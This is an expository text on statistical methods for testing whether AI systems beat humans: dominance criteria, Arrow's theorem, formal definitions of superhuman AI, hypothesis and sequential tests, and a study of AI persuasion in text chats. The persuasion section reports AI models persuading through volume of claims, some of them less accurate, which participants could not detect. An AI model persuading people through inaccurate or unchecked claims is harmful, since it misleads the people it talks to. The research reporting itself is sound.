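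A claim therefore needs a limited list of conditions, fixed before anyone sees the results. A sensible rule is to separate two conditions if users can tell them apart before choosing who does the work, or if different people suffer when the work goes badly. If neither is true of the two halves of condition 1, users always face a mixture of them, and separating them would not change anyone's decision. The spread of scores within the condition still matters, because work that scores 25 may do harm that work scoring 65 doesn't make up for.

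### Saying more without a single average

Most systems will turn out to be incomparable with humans, so a report needs a way to distinguish a near miss from a bad failure. The simplest is to give the share of conditions in which the system wins. Another is to state the weights under which it has the higher average:

| | Conditions won | Higher average than humans whenever | Share of all weightings |
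|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3 of 4 | condition 1 has less than half the weight | 97.5% |
| System B | 3 of 4 | condition 4 has less than half the weight | 98.6% |
| System C | 2 of 4 | conditions 3 and 4 together have less than a third | 72% |
| System D | 4 of 4 | always | 100% |

To find B's limit, give condition 4 the weight w₄ and put all the remaining weight where B's lead is smallest, which is condition 3. B's weighted lead is then 5(1 − w₄) − 5w₄, which is positive as long as w₄ is below one half. Any other way of dividing the remaining weight is better for B. The same reasoning gives A a limit of one half. (The higher limit of 73% given earlier for A assumed that the other three conditions had equal weights.)

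A range of weights is more useful than a single average because readers can check it against their own work. A clinic that knows condition 4 makes up a fifth of its cases can see that B would do better on average, without having to settle the exact weights of the other three.

The last column gives the chance that the system is ahead if every possible set of weights is equally likely. This figure is less informative than it looks. A is ahead under 97.5% of weightings, but not for a user who works only in condition 1, and no weighting of averages accounts for the accident that a score of 30 might cause.

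The share of conditions won also has a weakness, because it depends on how the tester divides the conditions. If a tester split condition 4 into ten kinds of case and B trailed in all of them, B's share would fall from three out of four to three out of thirteen. Testers should therefore report the size of each deficit alongside the count.

Subdominance measures those deficits by adding up how far a system falls short of beating a human by a chosen margin. With a margin of zero, the total is 10 points for A, 5 for B, 35 for C and 0 for D. With a margin of 5 points, even D falls 3 short, because it leads by only 2 in condition 4. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) proves that a system with zero subdominance is acceptable under any cost function that defines what the human demonstrator would accept. Users who disagree about the weights can all accept such a system.

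When each task produces its own partial order, a report can also describe how those orders vary. Rodemann and Blocher compared the performance and speed of three algorithms for training neural networks on eight problems. They kept all eight partial orders and measured how typical each one was. The least typical order, which an average would have hidden, came from training a language model on *War and Peace*, where the simplest algorithm beat two refinements of it.

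### Combining several metrics

A single condition can also have several metrics, and these may support different kinds of comparison. The distance between two accuracy scores in percentage points is meaningful, but a judge's ratings of "clear" and "unclear" give only an order. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* handles this with generalized stochastic dominance, which uses the order of every metric and uses distances only where they are meaningful.

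The method considers every way of assigning a value to results that meets two requirements:

- A result that is at least as good on every metric has at least as high a value.
- One improvement counts at least as much as another if it is at least as large on every metric with meaningful distances, and if on every order-only metric it starts no higher and ends no lower.

A system dominates humans if its average value is at least as high under all these valuations, and higher under at least one.

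Suppose an AI writes two clear reports that score 90 and 40 for accuracy, and people write two clear reports that score 70 and 50. The AI is 20 points ahead on one report and 10 behind on the other. Every permitted valuation counts the gain at least as much as the loss, so the AI dominates. If the AI's weaker report is unclear, the loss also includes a drop in clarity, and nobody has measured how much that matters. Some users would then prefer the AI's pair of reports and others the people's, so the two pairs are not comparable.

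A linear program, a standard method for minimizing a quantity under linear constraints, can check this automatically. Its unknowns are the values u of the different results, with the worst fixed at 0 and the best at 1. The two requirements become inequalities between the unknowns. The program then minimizes

the sum, over all results q, of u(q) × (AI's share of q − humans' share of q).

This sum is the AI's average value minus the humans'. If its minimum is zero or more, no permitted valuation favors the humans. In the example, the minimum is 0 when all four reports are clear. If the AI's weaker report is unclear, the minimum falls to −0.5, which occurs when every clear report is valued at 1 and the unclear one at 0. When the minimum is negative, the valuation the program returns describes a type of user for whom the AI would be the worse choice.

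With more than two contestants, the method reports the set that no other contestant strictly dominates. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, prove that this set is never larger than the undominated set under condition-by-condition dominance, and give an example in which it is smaller. One program has accuracies of 0.75, 0.85, 0.91 and 0.96 on four data sets, and another has 0.99, 0.91, 0.85 and 0.75. Neither program is more accurate on every data set, so neither dominates condition by condition. Both are slow on the first and last data sets and fast on the middle two, so reversing the order of the second program's results leaves its sequence of speeds unchanged. In that order, its accuracies equal the first program's in three places and are higher in the fourth, so only the second program remains undominated under the method.

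That extra ability to rank comes from ignoring which data set produced which result, so generalized stochastic dominance does not show that a system is better in every condition. With a single metric that only orders results, it is the same as first-order dominance. With a single metric whose distances are meaningful along the whole scale, it is equivalent to comparing averages, and even System A would pass. A report that uses it should say which metrics it treated as having meaningful distances.

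*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to human and AI writing. A person and a small, now outdated model, Qwen 2.5 7B, continued each of 50 passages, with the model using five procedures for choosing its words. The test used the size of the differences in an automatic score, but only the order of ratings from two of the paper's authors, who did not know the source of each text. It found significant evidence that none of the five procedures dominated the human writing. This is a modest conclusion, because human writing that is better in just one respect is not dominated. The conclusion could also have changed if as few as two of the 50 passages had come from a different population.

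### Why rankings are hard to merge

Readers may still want one complete ranking. Suppose a test compares a model, specialists and generalists, and each condition ranks the three. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more contestants and at least two rankings to merge, no rule can do all of the following:

- accept every possible combination of rankings and always produce a complete ranking without cycles
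- put the model above the specialists if every condition does
- order any two contestants using only how the conditions order those two
- avoid letting one condition always decide the result

Majority voting can produce cycles, like the earlier one among a model, specialists and generalists. Averaging the ranks avoids cycles, but adding a new contestant can then reverse the order of two others.

Arrow's theorem requires at least three contestants, so it does not apply to a comparison between one AI system and one human group. It also covers only rules that start from rankings. Averaging scores avoids the theorem by using the distances between scores, which requires a common scale and weights. Dominance avoids it by leaving some pairs of contestants unranked. According to *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, adding a third contestant never changes whether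 one of the original two dominates the other.

Both problems are common in practice. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared older language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, using accuracy, speed and output length as separate metrics. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. The researchers found such cycles in 51 subjects. When they ordered the models by average rank, adding a model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects. In world history, for example, Claude 3 Opus was ahead of GPT-3.5 until they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than every model already included.

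Gordienko and colleagues then looked for patterns that make cycles impossible. Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every combination of rankings, but real metrics may produce only some of them. Any one of three patterns is enough for majority voting to give a consistent ranking that also meets Arrow's other requirements:

- **Single-peaked rankings.** The models fit on a line, perhaps from small to large, such that each metric has a favorite point and ranks models lower the farther they are from it in either direction.
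- **Group-separable rankings.** Any set of three or more models splits into two groups such that every metric puts one group entirely above the other, though metrics may disagree about which group is on top.
- **Nearly identical rankings.** Any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

The first two patterns also require an odd number of metrics. At least one pattern held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. Majority voting often worked without these patterns, giving a consistent ranking in about 94% of individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. It always did so when all three metrics measured accuracy, and did so in 81% of cases when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency.

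Majority voting therefore gives a consistent ranking most reliably when the metrics measure nearly the same thing, and in that case a single ranking loses little information anyway. Conditions chosen because they might favor different contestants are less likely to fit these patterns. If majority voting produces a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, they report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 data sets from another collection, 40 gave a consistent ranking, 21 more had a single winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

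Even a consistent majority ranking supports a weaker claim than dominance does because, like a win rate, it leaves out the size of each win and loss.

### Definitions of superhuman AI

Several formal definitions of superhuman AI use dominance. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, requires an AI to outperform a representative human in at least one game, never to be outperformed in any, and never to play in a way experts would judge below average. The first two requirements amount to dominance, with each game as a condition.

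Ismail proves that no AI can meet this definition if the human can read its code and respond optimally while the AI cannot predict the human. The proof uses a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, and the total prize grows each time someone continues. People in experiments usually continue for a while and earn more than if they had stopped at once. An AI that almost always stops immediately earns less than they do, so it is below average. But if it continues often enough to avoid being below average, a human who has read its code can stop at the most profitable moment and earn more than the AI.

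This result depends heavily on the human's access to the code, and Ismail acknowledges that superhuman AI remains possible if any one of the assumptions is dropped. A comparison under equal conditions would not give only one player that access. Still, the proof shows that a single unusual game is enough to defeat a claim of superiority "in every game".

In *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) compare an AI with the whole human population. They call the AI supercompetent if it exceeds every human in every productive domain, such as coding or writing. They call it superintelligent if it dominates every mixture of human abilities, including the ability to coordinate with others. They call it "minimal AGI" if its abilities lie within the range of those mixtures.

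An AI that beats every individual in every domain also beats every mixture of individuals, because a team's average score in a domain cannot exceed that of its best member there. Superintelligence is stricter than supercompetence because it also covers coordination.

Mixtures do matter when several abilities combine into one output. In the paper's main example, coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers the reverse. Overall competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which a low score pulls down sharply, so each specialist alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 in each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 in both skills would have a competence of 3, which is higher than any specialist's but lower than the team's.

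An AI that scored 8 in both would exceed the competence of any team of these people. But it would not be supercompetent or superintelligent, because a coder would still score one point higher in coding. It also would not fit the paper's general definition of minimal AGI, because no mixture of coders and writers reaches 8 in both.

*Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) calls a system γ-superhuman if, with probability at least γ, its decisions are at least as good as a human's on every measure of accuracy and fairness. If the definition also required better decisions on at least one measure, at most 10% of human decision-makers could be 90%-superhuman. The share may be far lower, because two people's decisions can each be better on a different measure. If everyone in a group is best on some measure, no member dominates any other, so a system that dominated even a fifth of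 the group would dominate more members than any person in it does.

An informal definition can describe dominance while the accompanying score is an average. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, describes superintelligence as being better than humans at any task, but combines ten abilities into an index with a weighted geometric mean. This mean penalizes uneven results but still allows them. With equal weights, System A's geometric mean is 74 and the humans' is 62, even though A scores lower in condition 1. Chojecki's scale also sets thresholds for individual abilities, which come closer to what the description requires.

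One objection to dominance is that AI systems will almost never achieve it outside narrow tasks such as chess. To dominate in all cognitive work, an AI would have to beat the best person in each of hundreds of conditions. Dominance would also be a poor test of whether AI matters, because an AI can have large effects long before achieving it. In the main example of Imas and colleagues, introducing an AI that only matches average human ability lowers specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90, although everyone keeps their job.

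The objection is much weaker against dominance over a short list of relevant conditions. A hospital that wants to replace doctors in six kinds of case can reasonably require the system to be at least as good in all six, and if the system fails in one, the hospital knows to keep doctors for those cases. The objection also doesn't justify loosening the meaning of "better than humans at everything". If a system has exceptions, the claim can include them. One could write that System B beats humans in conditions 1 to 3, trails by 5 points in condition 4, and has the higher average whenever condition 4 makes up less than half of the work.

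## Testing each claim with limited data

The scores of Systems A to D were exact, so arithmetic was enough to check each criterion. Real testers have only a sample of people, runs and tasks, and another sample would give somewhat different scores. A statistical test limits how often luck in the sample produces a false claim. How much a passed test supports depends largely on its null hypothesis.

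### Two null hypotheses for dominance

Barrett and Donald (2003), in *Consistent Tests for Stochastic Dominance*, developed tests for dominance of any order, with dominance as the null hypothesis. For first-order dominance, the test finds the score at which the AI's CDF rises farthest above the humans' and rejects dominance if the gap is too large to be chance. According to *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (2016), a failure to reject means only that the evidence against dominance is insufficient.

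Small samples make this kind of test very easy to pass. Suppose a system fails so badly in 10% of cases that it scores lower than any human ever does, but beats humans in all the others. This system lacks dominance. The table shows how a simple version of the test, at the usual 5% level, would classify it.

| Scores on each side | Gap needed to reject dominance | Chance of catching this system |
|---|---|---|
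| 20 | 40 percentage points | 0.04% |
| 100 | 18 percentage points | 1% |
| 1,000 | 5.5 percentage points | over 99.9% |

With 20 scores a side, the system would have to fail eight times before the test rejected dominance. A developer who wants to pass therefore has a reason to collect few scores. A pass is informative only if the test had high power, meaning a high chance of detecting a violation that matters, as *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) notes. In this example, passing with 1,000 scores would be good evidence against a 10% failure rate, but not against a 1% rate.

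The weakness of these tests is that they miss violations of dominance. False alarms are less of a problem. *Modified Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney tests of stochastic dominance* (2022) ran one of Barrett and Donald's procedures on pairs of identical distributions, where it should reject dominance 5% of the time. It did so 6.9% of the time with 25 scores from each distribution and 5.2% with 1,000. The paper also warns that rescaling the scores can change the result of another popular test, even though it cannot change first-order dominance. A tester could exploit that, so a test that uses only the order of the scores is safer.

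Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, start from the opposite null hypothesis, that the system does not dominate. If the data rule that out, only dominance is left. At each score x, they divide the system's lead by its standard error, which measures how much the lead would typically vary from sample to sample:

t(x) = (F_H(x) − F_AI(x)) / standard error.

They then take the smallest t(x). If even that exceeds 1.645, they reject non-dominance at the 5% level.

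Suppose 100 people and 100 runs of an AI each receive one of three grades:

| | Fail | Pass | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| AI | 15% | 60% | 25% |

The AI fails less often and earns more distinctions, so it is ahead at both boundaries. Its t is 2.6 at the lower boundary but only 0.85 at the upper one. The data therefore neither establish nor refute dominance, and a tester should report the result as undecided. If 1,000 people and 1,000 runs gave the same percentages, the smaller t would be 2.7, which is enough to establish dominance.

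### Why the extreme tails stay unproved

With finely graded scores, no amount of data can establish dominance over the whole scale. At the lowest human score in the sample, exactly one person and no AI run has scored that low or lower, assuming the AI is ahead. Davidson and Duclos show that t is then about 1, whatever the sample size. If k of n people and no AI run score at or below x, then

t² = kn / (n − k).

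With 100 people, t first exceeds 1.645 when k is 3, so the range cannot start below the third-lowest human score. The same problem occurs at the top of the scale, where both CDFs approach 1.

Davidson and Duclos test dominance over a limited range. Even with income samples of 25,000 in Britain and 49,600 in the United States, they could rank the two countries only above about $1,500 a year.

For AI, the scores outside the range may be the accidents that matter most. A practical remedy comes from poverty research, where some economists treat everyone below a survival income as equally deprived. A hospital could likewise count every score below a safety limit as a failure and start the range at that limit. The test then includes the failures but doesn't measure how bad each one was. It may also require a lot of data. For a 90% chance of showing that a 1% failure rate is better than a 2% rate,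 a tester needs about 2,500 cases each for the AI and the humans.

For samples of a few hundred scores or fewer, the way the tester calculates the cutoff makes a large difference. The cutoff of 1.645 comes from a large-sample approximation. In simulations where dominance failed at a single point, Davidson and Duclos found that this cutoff gave false claims of dominance only 0.9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, when the larger sample had 64 scores. This strictness also left the test with very little power below about 500 scores. A bootstrap gave meaningful power with 64 scores. It estimates the cutoff by drawing many new samples from the observed scores, reweighted so that dominance just fails.

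Davidson's *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* extends the method to second-order dominance. The top of the scale is less of a problem in this case, because the gap between the two shortfall curves there equals the difference between the two means. The bottom remains difficult, which is a drawback because second-order dominance gives the lowest scores so much weight.

### People and tasks are both samples

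A claim about averages usually reaches beyond the people and tasks in the test. "AI writes better summaries than lawyers" is about lawyers who took no part and documents that nobody tested. The uncertainty must therefore cover the choice of both. If everyone does every task, and the AI does the same ones, the standard error of the AI's lead is roughly

√(a²/n + b²/m),

where n people have average scores with a standard deviation of a, and the AI's lead over them varies across m tasks with a standard deviation of b.

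Suppose the AI leads by 5 points in a test with 100 people and 25 tasks, where a is 10 and b is 20. If only the people are treated as a sample, the standard error is 1 point and the lead looks overwhelming. If the tasks are treated as a sample too, the standard error rises to 4.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 13. Recruiting a million people would barely help, because the tasks alone contribute 4 points. With 100 tasks and the original 100 people, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 9.4.

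Running the model more times does not add tasks. A persuasion experiment on ten policy issues has ten tasks, even if thousands of people take part. A tester can ignore variation between tasks only if the claim is limited to the tasks tested. That limit is reasonable for "the model beat the average candidate on this year's bar exam" but not for "the model knows more law".

A tester also has to decide which claim about the average to test. With Δ as the system's lead and m now standing for a margin, the largest difference that users would consider unimportant, there are three common choices:

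- **Superiority** means that Δ is above 0. The confidence interval must lie entirely above 0.
- **Non-inferiority** means that Δ is above −m. The interval may include 0 but must lie entirely above −m.
- **Equivalence** means that Δ is between −m and m. The whole interval must fit between them.

With a margin of 2 points, an interval from 1 to 5 shows superiority, one from −1 to 3 shows only non-inferiority, and one from −1 to 1 shows equivalence. An interval from −4 to 6 shows none of these, but many reports would call it "no significant difference", which many readers would take to mean that the two sides are equal.

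In the summer 2026 forecasting contest, the gap between professionals and bots was only 0.26 points. Equally skilled teams would show a gap at least that large 94% of the time, which implies a standard error of roughly 3.5 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 7 points in the professionals' favor to 6.5 in the bots'. That rules out anything like the 20-point gap of a year earlier, but the interval is too wide to establish equivalence with a margin of 2 points.

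Non-inferiority is often enough for a buyer, since a system that is almost as good as a person and much cheaper may be worth having. The people who would bear the loss should choose the margin before seeing the results, as with the tolerance for almost stochastic dominance.

### Passing in every condition

To show that a system is better in every condition, a tester can use an intersection-union test. Its null hypothesis is that the system is not better in at least one condition. The tester runs a separate superiority test in each condition and makes the claim only if all of them pass at the 5% level.

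Running many tests usually calls for a stricter level in each, because every extra test is another chance of a lucky success. Here a single lucky success is not enough. If the claim is false, there is some condition in which the system is not better, and the tester can make the claim only if that condition passes by mistake. The chance of this is at most 5%, however many other conditions there are. (Davidson and Duclos's smallest t works in the same way, with scores in place of conditions.)

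Requiring a system to pass every test reduces overall power. If it has a 90% chance of passing in each of ten independent conditions, it has only a 35% chance of passing them all. Raising that overall chance to 90% requires about 99% power in each test, which takes roughly 1.8 times as many scores per condition.

Small leads take even more data to confirm. System D leads humans by 5 points in three conditions and by 2 in the fourth. If individual scores on both sides have a standard deviation of 20, a tester needs about 410 scores from each side in each of the first three conditions and about 2,600 in the fourth to have a 90% chance of passing all four. A tester who knows roughly where the lead is smallest should collect most of the data there.

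This test is stricter than condition-by-condition dominance, which allows ties. A system that ties with humans in one condition will pass a superiority test there only 5% of the time, even with unlimited data. Requiring non-inferiority in every condition, with a small margin, and superiority in at least one matches dominance more closely. If the tester has not named the condition for superiority in advance, the superiority tests do need a correction, because a chance success in any condition would count. With ten conditions, the simplest correction is to test each for superiority at the 0.5% level.

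### Showing that the lead really changes hands

A failed intersection-union test does not show that humans are better in any condition. To show that they are better in some conditions, a tester can use a method that Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon devised in 1985 for medical treatments that help some groups of patients and harm others. Its null hypothesis is that either the system is at least as good as humans in every condition, or humans are at least as good as the system in every condition.

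The tester divides the lead in each condition by its standard error and squares the result, then adds up the squares separately for the conditions where the system is ahead and those where humans are. The reversal is significant if the smaller total exceeds a cutoff, which is 5.43 for four independent conditions at the 5% level.

With a standard error of 10 points in every condition, Systems B and C give:

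| | Leads over humans | Total where the system leads | Total where humans lead | Significant reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System B | +30, +20, +5, −5 | 13.25 | 0.25 | No |
| System C | +55, +15, −5, −30 | 32.5 | 9.25 | Yes |

C's weakness in condition 4 is too large to be due to chance. B's 5-point deficit there could easily be noise, and would be significant only if the standard error fell below about 2.1 points. Until then, a report should say that the data don't show who is better in condition 4. A tester who suspected condition 4 from the start could test it alone, which takes less data.

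### What "no human beat it" can show

Suppose a system outscores all 20 experts in a test. If a share p of such experts were better than the system, the chance of finding none of them in a random sample of 20 would be (1 − p)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 13.9%. So, at 95% confidence, up to about 14% of such experts could still be better than the system.

The system would have to beat 299 experts without a loss to bring the limit down to 1%. For large samples, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of experts. The same formula applies to runs of the system, so if none of 100 runs produces a perfect score, as in the emotion-recognition study, the true rate of perfect scores could still be as high as 3%.

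The calculation requires a random sample of experts and an accurate comparison with each. If the best experts were too busy to take part, the true share could be above 14%. If every expert did only a few tasks, one who is better than the system may have lost through bad luck. For a claim about the best person in the world, it makes more sense to find the leading candidates and test them at length, as chess programmers did, than to sample experts at random.

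### Checking results as they arrive

Most of these tests assume that the tester fixes the number of scores in advance. In practice, a hospital may compare an AI with its doctors every week and want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. With an ordinary test, each extra look is another opportunity for a significant result to appear by chance. Arnold, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Betting on Bets*, simulated this repeated checking with three standard dominance tests. The tests' false-rejection rates soon passed 5% and kept rising as more data came in.

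Arnold and colleagues replace the usual calculation with a series of bets against the null hypothesis. Take the null hypothesis that the AI dominates doctors. A skeptic starts with $1 and chooses a score z, such as 70. For each new pair of results, one from the AI and one from a doctor, the skeptic stakes a fraction λ of the money:

- If the AI scores 70 or less and the doctor scores more, the skeptic's money grows by the factor 1 + λ.
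- If the doctor scores 70 or less and the AI scores more, it shrinks by the factor 1 − λ.
- Otherwise nothing changes.

If the AI dominates, it is no more likely than the doctor to score 70 or less, so the skeptic cannot expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the skeptic's money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore check the results after every case, stop when the skeptic has $20, and reject dominance with at most a 5% risk of doing so wrongly.

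If the skeptic wins each bet with probability p and loses with probability q, the money grows fastest when the skeptic stakes a fraction λ = (p − q)/(p + q) of it. With p = 30% and q = 10%, the best stake is half the money, and reaching $20 takes roughly 57 pairs. Since p and q are unknown, the method estimates them from earlier results. It also spreads the money over many scores and gradually moves it to those where dominance seems to fail.

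Being able to stop at any time did not make the betting test much less efficient in the simulations. In one case where dominance failed, the betting test needed 117 pairs on average to detect the failure, and the fastest standard test needed 126. The method assumes that every pair comes from the same distributions. If the developer updates the model halfway through, that assumption fails and the hospital should start again at $1.

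A skeptic who runs out of money has not proved dominance. Arnold and colleagues show that no single bet can be expected to build up evidence in every case where dominance is true. Like Davidson and Duclos, they can establish dominance only over a limited range of scores, and their tests are sure to succeed eventually only if the two CDFs differ by some minimum amount throughout that range. When there are only a few possible scores, all known in advance, they run a separate bet at each score in the range and wait until even the least successful one reaches $20.

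### Certifying a classifier without true labels

Every test described so far needs correct scores. For many classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, the only answer key is a set of human labels that contains mistakes. Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, found a way to show that a model is more accurate than its average human annotator even if nobody knows the true labels. They calculate the highest accuracy the humans could have on average and the lowest the model could have, then check whether the model's figure is higher.

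The limit on human accuracy comes from how often people agree. If two annotators are each right 90% of the time, and their successes are independent, both are right on 81% of items and so agree on at least 81%. In reverse, people who agree on 81% of items can be right at most 90% of the time on average:

average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between annotators).

This assumes that when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely as usual to be right. The assumption is plausible because some items are easy for everyone.

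The limit on the model's accuracy is simply its agreement with the combined human label, usually a majority vote:

model accuracy ≥ agreement with the combined label.

When the annotators' combined label is right, a model that agrees with it is also right. For items where the label is wrong, Xu and colleagues assume that the model gives the true label at least as often as any particular wrong one, so its correct answers on those items make up for its mistaken agreements. Under this assumption, the model's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the combined label. For example, if annotators agree on 81% of items and a model matches their majority label on 93%, the model is at least 93% accurate and the average annotator is at most 90% accurate.

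Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on two tasks with known answers, in which ten online workers picked the most common color or shape in each of 100 images. On the shape task, workers were right 54.2% of the time overall and 58.6% of the time when another worker was right. When the majority label was wrong, the weaker of two models gave the true answer 57.9% of the time.

Xu and colleagues then applied the method to language models that are now obsolete. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with 10,000 items and five annotators for each, the limit on human accuracy was 87.9%. The best model agreed with the combined label on 91.9% of items, and the confidence that it beat the average annotator was 99.99%. On positive and negative film reviews, the best model scored 97.1% against a human limit of 93.9%, but with only 1,821 items and three annotators for each, the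 confidence was 62%. When the reviews had five possible ratings, the method could not certify that any model outperformed humans.

The 99.99% confidence depends on an approximate limit of 87.9%. The limit that Xu and colleagues prove is 90.4%, because it includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. With that limit, their formula gives a confidence of only about 71%. This is probably too pessimistic, since the 87.9% limit is exact if the annotators are equally accurate, but a report should state which limit it used.

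The assumption about the model's mistakes is more worrying. A model trained on human labels can learn the annotators' errors, such as reading sarcasm as praise. It would then agree with the majority where the majority is wrong, so its agreement would overstate its accuracy. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions against some true labels where possible. Getting true labels may be impossible for film reviews, but a hospital could confirm a few hundred diagnoses with biopsies. Even then, the certificate would show only that the model beats a single typical annotator on the average criterion, not that it beats an expert or the annotators' majority vote.

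### Matching the test to the claim

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Data needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher average | The system's mean is no higher than the humans' | Many people and many tasks | Counting only people as a sample |
| Nearly as good on average | The system's mean is lower by at least the margin | The same, with a margin fixed in advance | Reading "no significant difference" as "equal" |
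| First-order dominance | At some score in the range, humans are at least as likely to exceed it | Often hundreds of scores a side, and a range without the extreme tails | Treating a failure to refute dominance as proof |
| Second-order dominance | For some target in the range, the system's average shortfall is at least as large | Many low scores, on a scale that users accept | Leaving out the worst results along with the tail |
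| Better in every condition | In at least one condition, the system is not better | Enough for about 99% power in each of ten conditions | Inferring it from a large average lead |
| The lead changes hands | One side is at least as good in every condition | Precise results where each side leads | Taking one negative difference as a real weakness |
| Fewer than 1% of experts are better | At least 1% of such experts are better | 299 randomly chosen experts, none of them better | Concluding that no expert is better because none in the sample was |
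| More accurate than the average annotator | The model is no more accurate | Several human labels per item, and some true ones | Crediting a model for copying human mistakes |

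## Three claims checked: persuasion, driving and strategy games

AI persuaders, driverless taxis and game-playing programs have all outperformed people on average in large, careful comparisons, and the evidence for these leads is convincing. It is harder to find the conditions under which each lead shrinks or disappears.

### Persuasion in text chats

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and several groups of people could change someone's mind. In the main experiments, online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text chat of about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software randomly matched each participant with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot discussing a neutral topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was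 human. A persuader's effect is the difference in final agreement between that persuader's participants and the control group, in percentage points.

The humans were skilled, and the debaters among them had a lot of help. All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted for the policies they thought they could argue best. They also had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and cash bonuses that depended on how they did relative to AI. The selected laypeople were the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament, and the canvassers were professionals who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations.

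| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The figure for coached debaters compares them with AI conversations from the same experiment, while the other rows use AI's average over three experiments. Uncoached debaters trailed AI by 6.0 points within their own experiment, compared with 4.6 points against the three-experiment average.

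Coaching therefore seems to have cut the gap from 6.0 points to 4.1. The debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the participant, and read what the AI would have written in their place. But the debaters themselves improved by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so it is unclear whether the coaching made them more persuasive.

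The intervals in the table treat the ten policies as fixed. AI's lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across them. If the ten were a random sample of policies, that spread would contribute a standard error of only about 0.7 points, and the interval for the lead over elite debaters would widen to roughly 2.6 to 6.6 points. The result probably extends to similar, untested policies.

AI was significantly ahead on all ten policies, so it passes an intersection-union test, which requires a significant result in every condition. Hackenburg and colleagues also divided the participants in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological traits, and AI was significantly ahead in 45 of the 49 resulting groups. If AI led in all 49 groups and each test had a 92% chance of detecting the lead, about four tests would still miss it, so the four nonsignificant results are not evidence that humans did better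 in any group.

These breakdowns appear to pool all the human persuaders, from random laypeople to world champions. They support the claim that AI beat this mixed group on every policy, which is weaker than the claim that it beat elite debaters on each one.

The study also estimated each human persuader's effect separately. There were 318 estimates for 275 people, because the returning debaters have one from before coaching and one from after. The highest was 9.9 points, below the AI average of 13.9 in the same two experiments.

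This doesn't prove that AI beats every individual, because people held only about 8 to 25 conversations each, depending on their group, which is too few to measure one person accurately. To reduce the noise, the method pulls each estimate toward the average of the person's group, which also makes it hard for anyone to stand out. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 16 if everyone were exactly as persuasive as AI, so these three are not evidence that anyone was better. But even if perfect measurements showed that none of the 56 debaters was better than AI, up to about 5% of all such debaters could still be better, at 95% confidence.

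### What happens when AI has to write like a person

AI lost its lead when it had to write at human speed and length. Normally it answered in under a second, with 294 words on average, while elite debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues made some AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words. These were as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. That interval lies entirely within a margin of 2 points either way, which shows equivalence by that standard.

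The experiment changed speed and length together, so it cannot separate their effects. Its results do suggest that AI gained its advantage by supplying more information. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims closely predicted persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were very poor at telling when a partner was making things up. Some models were more accurate than the human groups and others were far less accurate, so being more persuasive does not imply being better informed or more honest.

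Whether the slowed AI is the fair comparison depends on the question. The tie is the relevant result for judging whether AI chooses better arguments, word for word. A campaign that deploys a chatbot will not slow it down, so the relevant figure for its opponents is the lead of several points.

AI's lead also shrank with time. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The remaining lead was 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4.

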